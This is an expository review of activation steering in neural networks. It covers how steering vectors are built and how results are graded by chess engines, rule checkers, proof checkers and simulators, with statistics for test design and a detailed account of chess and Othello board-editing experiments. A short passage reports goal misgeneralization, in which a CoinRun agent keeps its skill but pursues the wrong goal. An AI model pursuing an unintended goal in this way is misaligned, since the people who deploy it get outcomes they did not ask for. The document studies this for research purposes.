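# Grading activation steering with chess engines, proof checkers and simulators

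## Steering a network and judging the result from outside

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. For example, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) added a vector inside a small language model that had learned chess from game records, then had the model play thousands of games against the chess engine Stockfish. Comparing the win rates with and without the vector showed whether it improved the model's play, without anyone having to judge the games.

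In most uses of steering, no program can check the result. Researchers steer language models to be more truthful or to refuse fewer requests, and whether an answer has become more truthful is often a matter of judgement. But in games, formal proofs and simulated worlds, a program can check whether a move is legal, a proof holds or a robot reached its target.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

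A transformer, the type of network in most of this work, receives a sequence of items. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the network of Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, they are the 64 squares of the board. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each item and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Karvonen's two models, one with 8 layers and the other with 16, have 512 activations per character at each layer.

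A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for intervening on language models, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other positions in the sequence, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. The running total x is the residual stream. Steering is simple because this stream is a sum. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 9 becomes part of the total, and layer 10 processes it in the same way as layer 9's own output.

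### Building a steering vector

Write h for the residual stream at a chosen layer. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a fixed direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

The usual recipe for v needs two piles of inputs that differ in the property of interest. The researcher runs the network on both piles, averages the activations within each, and subtracts:

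v = (mean of h over class A) − (mean of h over class B)

Karvonen used two sets of games, one by strong players and one by weak players. *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025) used proof steps with and without an explanation in ordinary language.

A simple model shows why the subtraction works. Suppose the activation is m + c + e for an input in class A and m + e for an input in class B, where m is what all the inputs share, c is what membership of class A adds, and e is specific to each input. Averaging over N independent inputs shrinks the e terms roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and subtracting the class B average from the class A average cancels m and leaves c.

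Both assumptions about c can fail. It contains every systematic difference between the piles, including those the researcher did not intend. Strong players probably reach different positions from weak ones, and that difference goes into the vector along with skill. In addition, c can vary from one input to another. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a concept's direction changes from one question to the next. For concepts whose direction changed a lot, the average was a poor compromise, and the best steering score found tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.46).

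The experimenter must still choose the layer and the strength. Too large an α ruins the output. Karvonen's model, for example, produced illegal moves and random characters. Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials per search over all layers and nine strengths, and the range of settings that worked was broad for some concepts and narrow for others. A steering result is therefore often the best of many attempts, and it needs to be compared with the result from a vector that carries no information about the property. The simplest such control is a random direction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make their control vector by shuffling the examples between the two piles before subtracting.

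### Probes, features and patches

Three other tools come up alongside steering vectors. The first is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on Leela's network. On puzzles that the network solves, the probe predicts the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

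Each number in the residual stream tends to respond to several unrelated things, because a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem. It is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large set. Raising one feature by α adds α times its direction to the stream, which is the same formula as before, except that v now comes from the SAE.

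Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela's network on chess puzzles, and again on the same boards with one small change that altered the network's preferred move. They then copied the activation of a single square at a single layer from the second run into the first. In one of the puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. Copying the activation of the square where White's next piece would land (h4 in this puzzle) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% probability to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the most influential one lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55. The network evidently stores information about the later move on that square and uses it to choose the present one. The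 experiment requires knowing the correct move in advance, which the puzzle collection supplied.

### What makes a judge a verifier

Here, a verifier is a judge outside the network that scores its output by rules, search, proof checking or simulation. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any function that scores responses, including language models. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, are stricter and require a verifier to track the truth, take far less work than generating an answer, and stay reliable when a system optimises against it. They find verifiers that meet these conditions only in proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Wei's criteria, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, include speed, scale, low noise and agreement on what counts as good.

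The last two lists are for training, which uses the judge's verdicts as rewards and needs a great many of them. Someone who wants to know what an intervention did can use a slower judge, but it must be independent of the network and of how the vector was built, more reliable than the network at the task, and able to judge the outputs that the intervention produces.

A test can easily lose its independence from the way the steering vector was built. Robertson and colleagues used a written definition of each concept to generate the test questions, the judge's instructions and the prompts that yield the vector. A vector that captured little more than the definition's vocabulary might do well on such a test. The same problem can arise with a chess engine. If a researcher builds v from positions sorted by Stockfish's evaluation, a better score from Stockfish afterwards is partly circular evidence.

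Reliability matters more when the researcher has searched over many settings. Reddy M and Karmakar consider N candidates from which one keeps the highest scorer. If score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then in standard units

expected true quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest score

For 50 independent candidates, the expected highest score is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's true quality is only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the score exaggerates the gain by a factor of two. The settings in a steering search are not independent, and Reddy M and Karmakar found the formula inaccurate outside the normal model, where one judge with a correlation near 0.5 achieved about 0.32 of the value of a perfect judge. In all their tests, however, more faithful judges yielded better selections. Repeating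 the measurement on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to make the choice, removes the exaggeration due to luck but not the judge's consistent biases.

A judge no better than the network helps little, even without a search. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model that checks arguments near the limit of its own competence may reject sound ones and accept flawed ones.

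Coverage is the easiest property to overlook. Kirtania and Iyer's steered provers mix informal comments with formal steps, and some of their proofs succeeded even though the informal reasoning was wrong. The proof checker ignores comments, so passing the check is not evidence that they are correct.

### Four kinds of verifier

Rule checkers are the simplest external graders. A program that implements the rules of chess can classify any string as a legal move or not, without error and without reference to how the steering vector was built. However, legality says little about the quality of a move, since a legal move can still lose the game at once.

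A search-based chess engine grades quality by exploring continuations from a position and returning an evaluation of it. The engine is usually much stronger than the networks it grades. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3692 Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results, and predicts that the original Stockfish, at 2747, would win none of 100 games against it. Leela's network without search rates above 2600 on the website Lichess, though ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. Engines also make mistakes. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions of Leela with search and a newer network beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Such mistakes hardly matter when grading a small language model, but they matter a good deal when grading a top engine. An engine can evaluate any legal position but not the result of an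 illegal move, so experimenters first run each move through a rule checker.

Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from what precedes it. They are far more reliable than any other grader, and persuasive wording cannot get an invalid proof accepted. But they check only the formal text, and Reddy M and Karmakar note that nobody has solved the problem of translating empirical claims, such as the promise of a drug target, into a checkable form. A rejected or unfinished proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is false or the prover merely failed to prove it.

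A simulator can compute the consequences of anything an agent does within the simulated world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language model in grid mazes between 7 and 15 cells wide and used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes, so they could mark every step as optimal or not. But a simulator doesn't rank outcomes. Somebody has to specify which outcome counts as success, and an agent may be pursuing a different one.

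### Competence, goal and style

An intervention can change a network's competence (how well it does a task), its goal (which outcome it pursues) or its style (how it proceeds among roughly equal ways of getting there). An agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Its reward was low although its skill was intact. No score on the training levels could have revealed the wrong goal, because running right always led to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system was capable of the intended goal in the new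 setting, and otherwise treats it as a failure of capability.

That condition suggests a measurement. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

An agent that scores 15 where random action would score 10 and full effort would score 20 has a value of 0.5. The full-effort score is estimated from separate tests of the subtasks. Most of the models tested could estimate the height of a block fairly well when that was the only task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. This suggests testing the subtasks before and after steering. If the total score falls but the subtask scores don't, lost skill is an unlikely explanation.

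Style is harder to measure. In chess, it consists of recurring choices about openings, risk and when to simplify. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Masters* that champions with opposite styles have reached the top. They therefore test strength with games against Stockfish, and separately measure style by how well a model predicts a particular grandmaster's moves.

Style and goals are not always easy to tell apart. Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. Their agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its share of optimal steps was 76.0% with the key present and 74.3% without it, so the preference barely affected a score based on the shortest route. A preference between equally short routes could be called style. In another maze, where the key was again useless, 75% of the agent's non-optimal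 steps led towards it. A preference that makes an agent waste steps looks more like a goal, or at least a distraction. In some settings, an observer cannot tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, whose random wandering is compatible with the pursuit of cheese.

Suppose a steered chess network trades queens where it used to attack. It may be overlooking more than before, it may be playing for a draw, or the two moves may be equally good and only its preference has changed. The move alone does not show which explanation is right. If the engine's evaluation stays level, the trade shows no loss of competence in that position. If the evaluation drops by half a pawn, the network may have misjudged the position or may be pursuing a different aim. The evaluation cannot be used to tell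 these apart, because it is based on the assumption that the player wants to win. A language model's commentary would not identify the cause either, because the model can write a plausible reason for any of the three.

Researchers who steer language models usually have to grade text, and they commonly use another language model, an LLM judge, to do it. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods, GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept. Tests with answer keys, in mathematics and general knowledge, are used only to measure side effects. With a chess engine or a proof checker, researchers can measure the intended effect from outside too.

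## Turning games, proofs and runs into measurements

Held-out cases and control vectors let a researcher distinguish the effect of a particular steering vector from luck and from the effect of any disturbance of the same size.

### The design of a test

A sound test uses three sets of cases. The researcher builds the vector on a fitting set, tries layers and strengths on a validation set, then fixes everything before grading the network once on an evaluation set. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) divides its chess puzzles this way for each of three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. In a fork, one piece attacks two others. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front. No puzzle belongs to more than one group.

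Some experiments merge the first two sets. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, amplified SAE features in Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. For each chess concept, they tried 20 combinations of strength and number of features on training positions, then graded the best one on held-out positions. The final grade is still unbiased, though the chosen strength may suit new positions less well than the training positions.

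When there are few cases, a researcher can split them at random, choose the steering setting on one part, grade it on the other, and average the results over many such splits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which steers Leela's network with vectors for chess concepts, uses this method.

Held-out positions can also appear in the training data, because many games share their openings. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) drew their test positions from a different month's games than their training positions, but 14.7% of the test positions still appeared in the training data, as did 1.33% of their puzzles. Splitting the data by whole games and removing duplicate positions avoids most of this overlap.

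The evaluation set is then used for three comparisons. The first is with no intervention, and the second is with random directions of the same size. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses 50 random directions and expresses every strength as a multiple of the average activation length at the layer, so that a strength of 1 means a comparable push at every layer. It also tunes the strength of each random vector in the same way as for the real vectors, to avoid comparing a tuned vector with untuned ones. A concept vector no better than a random one would beat all 50 only about once in 51 tries.

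Jiao and colleagues' results show why this control is useful. At ratings below 1200, amplifying the relevant features raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to 16.3%. The small rise under random features may come from the choice of positions. They selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting, so at that setting a disturbance can only raise the share of best moves.

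A random direction is a weak baseline, however. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of the activations in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. A random vector therefore probably misses most of the directions the network uses. Outperforming it shows that the direction matters, but a vector built for pins might improve all tactical play. To test for that, the researcher applies a vector for a related but different concept, such as forks, to the same pin puzzles. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar check on output layers they had retrained for single concepts. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse on average than the original layer at every rating level except the lowest.

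### Grades and their formulas

In a match of N games with W wins and D draws, the score is

S = (W + D/2) / N

and the corresponding Elo difference from the opponent is

400 · log10(S / (1 − S))

A score of 50% means an Elo difference of zero, 64% means about +100 and 76% about +200. The same gain in score adds more Elo near the extremes. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, and going from 90% to 95% adds 130. Ratings also become unreliable there, so a match gives the most reliable rating when the players are of similar strength. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had C1, a language model that reasons about chess in text, play 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. C1 drew 12 and won none, which gives it a rating of about 1112, with a 95% interval from 968 to 1190. Twelve more draws would have added about 120 points.

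Centipawn loss grades single moves. If the engine's best move leaves the player half a pawn ahead (+50) and the move played leaves the player a pawn and a half behind (−150), the loss is 200. An average over many moves treats all such losses alike, although dropping two pawns from a level position may cost the game and dropping two from a lead of ten hardly matters. Lichess therefore converts an evaluation cp, in centipawns, into an estimated probability of winning:

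WR = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp))

A fall from 0 to −200 centipawns lowers this probability from 50% to 32%, while a fall from +1000 to +800 lowers it from 97.5% to 95.0%. Jiao and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the probability by at least 10 percentage points. That requires a loss of about 110 centipawns from a level position and about 470 from +1000.

Stockfish gives no centipawn score when it finds a forced mate, and Ruoss and colleagues set the converted value of all such positions to 100%. Their network, which learned from these values, sometimes switched between different ways of winning and risked a draw. Every one of those moves could have a loss of zero even if the game ended in a draw, so a researcher who grades only single moves would miss the failure.

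For proofs, the usual grade is the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts passes the checker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of proving a theorem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Both arms must have the same number of attempts and the same limits on length and search, because extra attempts alone can raise the score. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested ChessGPT-Base, a language model trained on chess text, on mate puzzles. The model found the right move in 27.9% of positions with one try and in 58.7% with ten. If every position had offered the same 27.9% chance per try, ten tries would have solved about 96%. The positions evidently varied a lot in difficulty, and repeated tries helped little on the hard ones. A vector that makes a prover's attempts more varied could therefore raise its pass rate at ten attempts while lowering it at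 one.

In a simulator, the task success rate p is the share of runs in which the agent meets the success condition within a fixed number of steps. Its standard error over n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so 100 runs with a success rate near 50% give a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points.

### How many games are enough

Karvonen's steered chess model offers a worked example, with 5,000 games in each arm. In one setting its score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, and in another from 69.6% to 72.3%. The ratings relative to the opponent are

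16.7% → −279 and 43.2% → −48, a gain of about 232 Elo

69.6% → +144 and 72.3% → +167, a gain of about 23 Elo

Ignoring draws, which make the results slightly less variable, the standard error of the smaller gain is

√(0.696 × 0.304 / 5000 + 0.723 × 0.277 / 5000) ≈ 0.009

The gain of 0.027 is about three standard errors, and the gain of 0.265 is about 30, which is too large for luck to explain. The smaller gain deserves more caution because Karvonen reports the best results from a range of layers and strengths. If the same games were used to choose the layer and strength and to measure the gain, three standard errors overstates the evidence.

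With fewer games the smaller gain would have vanished in the noise. Badanin gives 95% intervals of about ±70 Elo for a rating based on 100 games and ±30 for one based on 1,000. A formula for the half-width, again ignoring draws, is

340 / √(N · S(1 − S))

For evenly matched players it gives ±68 at 100 games and ±22 at 1,000, so Badanin's second figure is somewhat conservative. The difference between two ratings is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either rating. For a model that scores around 70%, a gain of 23 Elo would have an interval of about ±105 at 100 games per arm, ±33 at 1,000 and ±15 at 5,000.

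Badanin's repeated tests support this. CHSM8, a chess network that follows written descriptions of a playing style, rated 1817 in one batch of 1,000 games and 1776 in another, with the same weights. An instruction to attack at all costs appeared to lower one version's rating by 66 points over 100 games, but the drop was 165 points over 1,000 games. Badanin also picked the main model as the best of about 70 noisy runs, and warns that part of its lead is probably luck.

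### Why paired tests need fewer cases

A prover can prove some theorems with or without steering and fails on others either way. Testing the steered and unsteered prover on the same theorems avoids the noise that separate random samples would add by differing in difficulty. Only theorems whose result changes then affect the comparison. If, out of n theorems, b are proved only with steering and c only without it, steering changes the pass rate by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

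Suppose a prover goes from proving 200 of 500 theorems to proving 220, with 30 gained and 10 lost. The net gain of 20 is more than three times its standard error, which is √40, or 6.3. If the two pass rates, 40% and 44%, came from separate samples of 500 theorems, they would differ by only 1.3 standard errors.

Pairing has a similar benefit on real results. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) retrained Leela's network by having it play against itself, then tested the original and retrained networks on the same 100,000 puzzles. One retrained network solved 1,405 puzzles that the original had failed and failed 383 that the original had solved. The standard error of its 1.02 percentage point gain is 0.04 points with pairing and would be 0.10 without it. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of puzzles, the paired test needs only about a sixth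 as many puzzles for the same precision.

Games are harder to pair, since they diverge as soon as the two versions choose different moves. Miłosz and colleagues have their networks play each opening twice, once with each colour, so that neither network benefits from starting in the better position. The openings also need to vary because two networks that always play their top move will repeat the same game from the same start, and the repeats add no information.

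### Signatures of competence, goal, style and damage

Several grades together can narrow down the cause of a change in behaviour. The table below is inferred from the definitions of competence, goal and style, not from experiments. "Plain damage" means the intervention disrupts the computation in general.

| Cause | Valid outputs | Grade for the intended goal | Subtasks tested separately | Pattern in the choices | Random vector of equal size |
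|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower competence | Still common | Falls, most on hard cases | The relevant ones fall | Mistakes serve no common aim | Smaller effect |
| Changed goal | Still common | Falls where the old and new goals conflict | Hold up | Choices lead to a different outcome, even at a cost | Smaller effect |
| Changed style | Still common | Roughly level | Hold up | Different picks among nearly equal options | Smaller effect |
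| Plain damage | Rarer | Falls, on easy cases too | Fall, including unrelated ones | None, or mere repetition | Similar effect |

As in CoinRun, a changed goal is visible only where the old and new goals conflict, so the evaluation set must include such cases. The researcher also needs a guess at the new goal to grade the same outputs against it.

Real cases may not match any single row. CHSM8's rating dropped by 150 points when the prompt told it to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, while its strength without a prompt stayed about the same as before the last stage of training. Badanin notes that the drop doesn't show whether the model was following the instruction to attack or simply playing badly. Checks per move rose only from 0.068 to 0.075, which is little evidence of a new aim. Other signs of an attack, such as pieces massed near the king, might reveal more.

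### How settings change the grade

The way a test handles illegal moves can hide the damage done by steering. *Policy Gradient Steering* and Badanin both restrict the network to legal moves, so its outputs stay valid however badly the vector disrupts it. If the network can choose any move, its score depends on the penalty for illegal ones. Karvonen required steered models to keep more than 98% of their moves legal. At exactly 98%, with independent errors, a model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only 45% of games. Such a model would lose most of its games from illegal moves alone if each one meant a forfeit, but it might score well if it were allowed to try again.

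Retries also complicate ratings. Tang puts ChessLLM, another chess language model, at 1530 Elo, based on 100-game matches in which the model had up to ten tries per move. Its developers had calculated a different figure by updating the rating after each game, using a step size they did not disclose.

How the network picks its move also has a large effect on its measured rating. It can always play its top choice or sample a move at random according to its probabilities. Miłosz and colleagues found that concentrating the original network's move probabilities, without changing its weights, raised its rating by 361 points in games where moves were sampled. A steering vector that only concentrated these probabilities could therefore appear to improve the network's skill. Having the network play its top choice in both arms removes most of that effect.

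The engine's version and search limits also matter when the engine is the opponent. Karvonen's unsteered 16-layer model scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16 with a time limit on the engine's search, and 69.6% with a limit of 100,000 positions per move. This 5.6-point gap is about twice the 2.7-point gain from steering in the worked example, so a steered score under one limit can't be meaningfully compared with an unsteered score under the other. A limit on positions has the advantage of not depending on the computer's speed. Karvonen also stopped games at turn 90 and awarded a win to any side more than 100 centipawns ahead, so the engine's evaluation decided some of the results.

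How an engine's thinking time is divided affects its rating. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 16 either 50 milliseconds for each legal move or 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total in a typical position with 30 legal moves. Its rating was 2711 with the time divided among moves and 2935 with the time pooled. Search depth also affects centipawn loss, because a deeper search can change which move is best. Jiao and colleagues use Lichess's stored evaluations where they exist, typically from a depth above 30, and otherwise run Stockfish to depth 20.

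As Badanin describes it, Stockfish with a strength limit plays strong moves and inserts deliberate mistakes, so a network that is good at punishing mistakes may earn a higher rating against it than against people. Against this opponent, one version of CHSM8 earned a rating of 1890 and another network, Otter, earned 2021. Based on these ratings, CHSM8 should score 32% against Otter, but it scored 56.1% over 1,000 games. A Bradley–Terry model, which fits one strength per player to the results of all matches at once, puts CHSM8 slightly ahead. But a single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

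The largest discrepancy is between ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network, which plays without search. It was rated 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament against other engines. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to score 97% against one with the lower. The network was also rated 2299 against bots on Lichess, but this doesn't independently confirm the tournament rating, because Ruoss and colleagues used it to anchor the tournament scale. When Badanin ran the network against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, the network was rated 2505.

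Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and gain when the network fails to finish the game. Humans and bots seldom meet on Lichess, so their rating scales may have drifted apart. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A difference between scales would not affect a comparison of the network with and without steering against the same opponents. The other two reasons would affect that comparison. For example, a vector that reduced tactical mistakes could add many points against bots and few against people.

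A direct match between the steered and unsteered networks removes the need to choose an outside opponent, but it may give a different result. Miłosz and colleagues rated their retrained networks in a tournament and also played each against the original. One network was rated about level with the original in the tournament, at −0.5 Elo, but scored 53% in 1,000 games against it, or about +19 Elo.

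## A chess language model with its board and skill edited

Karvonen's experiments grew out of work on Othello that used the game's rules as the verifier. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

### Board edits in Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal Othello games. The model received only lists of moves, with no board or rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised its training games, they trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

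A probe could read the board from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7% per square. To find out whether the model used this internal board, Li and colleagues altered it. They picked one disc, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour, and let the network finish its computation. After a single edit, the next layer partly restored the original disc using activations that the edit had not changed, so they repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

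The rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves with the model's N most likely moves. They counted each wrong move twice, once as a false prediction and once for the legal move it displaced. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have copied those answers from its training games, because none of them contained such a board.

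Li and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe because linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, and they could edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Changing a disc's colour reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

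An accurate probe did not guarantee a successful edit. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, read the board with 99.5% accuracy from the last two layers of a similar model, but editing it there had no visible effect on the next move. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers models trained on several versions of the rules. Conversely, a probe trained on one version there could edit boards under another almost as well as that version's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

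### Training on real chess games

Karvonen notes that the Othello methods, developed on a model trained on random games, had worked poorly on a model trained on games between people, and suspected that its dataset of about 133,000 games was too small. Chess offered far more data, so Karvonen trained two models on 16 million games from Lichess. The 8-layer model has 25 million parameters and the 16-layer model has 50 million.

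Both models read a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 32 characters, and learned only to predict the next character. They were given no board, no rules and no reward for winning. Even so, 99.6% of the smaller model's moves and 99.8% of the larger model's were legal. Every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not just replaying old games.

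Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece, again labelled as the mover's or the opponent's. On 10,000 new games, the best probe for the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The best probe for an untrained network of the same size classified 74.7% correctly, helped by the many empty squares. If the larger model's probe made errors independently across squares, it would get all 64 right in only 77% of positions. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make the true figure higher.

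### Erasing a piece

Karvonen's board edit removes one piece from the model's internal board but leaves the game record unchanged. The test has four steps:

1. Find the model's most likely move, for example a pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Take the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" and subtract it from the residual stream at several layers.
3. Sample five moves from the edited model.
4. Check each move against the rules, on a board from which the pawn has also been removed.

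If the missing piece is the one that the model was about to move, an edit that does nothing scores badly. Removing a piece at random would leave most moves legal, and the model would probably not have moved that piece anyway, so even an edit that did nothing would score well.

Karvonen ran this test on 5,000 positions and graded the same moves on both boards:

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
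|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models score about 41% on the altered board because they do not always choose the missing piece. An edited score therefore means little without this baseline. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

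(edited − unedited) / (normal legality − unedited)

For the 16-layer model this is (92.0 − 40.5) / (99.9 − 40.5), or 87%, and for the 8-layer model it is 84%.

The fall in legality on the real board helps to show that the model was using an altered board. Karvonen gives the example of a queen on d3 moving to c2, which is illegal while the pawn stands there and legal once it has gone. Without the fall in legality, the improvement might mean only that subtracting the pawn's direction made pawn moves from c2 less likely, leaving the model to choose among other moves that were legal all along.

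The table shows that such moves must have been fairly common. In the 16-layer model, 14.6% of the edited model's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece removed, so they went to the empty square or passed through it. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 8.6%. The unedited models almost never made an illegal move on the real board, so just suppressing the favourite move would not produce these moves so often. The edit evidently changed what the model computed about that square.

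The drop from 99.9% to 85.4% overstates the damage, because at least 6.6 points of it come from moves that were legal on the altered board. A clearer sign of failure is that 8.0% of moves were illegal on the altered board, compared with about 0.1% for the unedited model on the real one. These could be moves of the piece that the edit was meant to remove, or errors elsewhere on the board.

Checking legality can also miss damage to the model's board. When Karvonen erased the c2 pawn and ran the probes again, the pawn was gone from c2, but the other white pawns had become less distinct. An error about a distant pawn affects legality only if the model makes a move that depends on that pawn. The Othello grade was stricter because Li and colleagues also counted the legal moves that their model left out. They could do this because every legal move was equally likely in the training games. A chess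 model trained on human games gives most legal moves little probability because they are bad, so leaving one out is not an error.

The layer and strength of the edit made a large difference. When Karvonen edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 7.7% at the first layer to 85.5% at the fifth, then fell to 42.5% at the last. The last layer's result is close to the 41.0% for no edit, which suggests that the change came too late to affect the move, as in Hazineh and colleagues' Othello model. The first layer's result is far worse than no edit, so the vector must have disrupted the model's play there.

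The 92.0% came from using one fixed strength for all positions. When Karvonen searched for a separate strength for each move, he found one that produced a legal move about 98% of the time. That figure is an upper bound, because the search used the rule checker's results to choose the strength. A formula that set the strength from the probe's output, without using those results, did 1 to 2 points worse than the fixed strength.

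### Probe edits, SAE edits and random vectors

Karvonen's board test had no random-vector control, but a later experiment on a similar model did. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games. The model writes each move as two tokens, the starting square and then the destination square. They also erased the piece that the model was about to move.

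Their grade is the total probability the model gives to next tokens that could form part of a legal move. This avoids the noise of sampling a few moves and gives partial credit when the edit shifts only some of the probability. But it covers only one token, so it does not check a complete move.

In tests of 498,058 edits of all kinds, the unedited model put 99.7% of its probability on legal tokens for the real board and 41.0% on legal tokens for the altered one. Subtracting the probe's direction raised the second figure to 88.8%, which is 81% of the possible improvement. The direction of the edit clearly mattered, not just its size, since a random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe vector.

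Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. Unlike a probe vector, these activations came from a real position, but the model then put only 55.0% of its probability on legal tokens for the current board and 62.0% on legal tokens for the later one. The combined activations apparently matched neither board.

They then compared probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in another 403,848 edits. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features at each layer and used it to build two kinds of vector. For the first, they trained a probe on the SAE's features and translated its weights back into the residual stream. For the second, they took the difference between the features' averages over positions with and without a given piece. With either vector, about 41% of the probability went to tokens that were legal for the altered board.

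Davis and colleagues report success rates of 88% for probe edits and 41% for SAE edits. The 41% is misleading as a success rate because the unedited model also scores 41.0%, so the SAE edits had almost no effect. The tiny improvement was statistically significant, with p-values below 0.00001, but only because the sample was so large.

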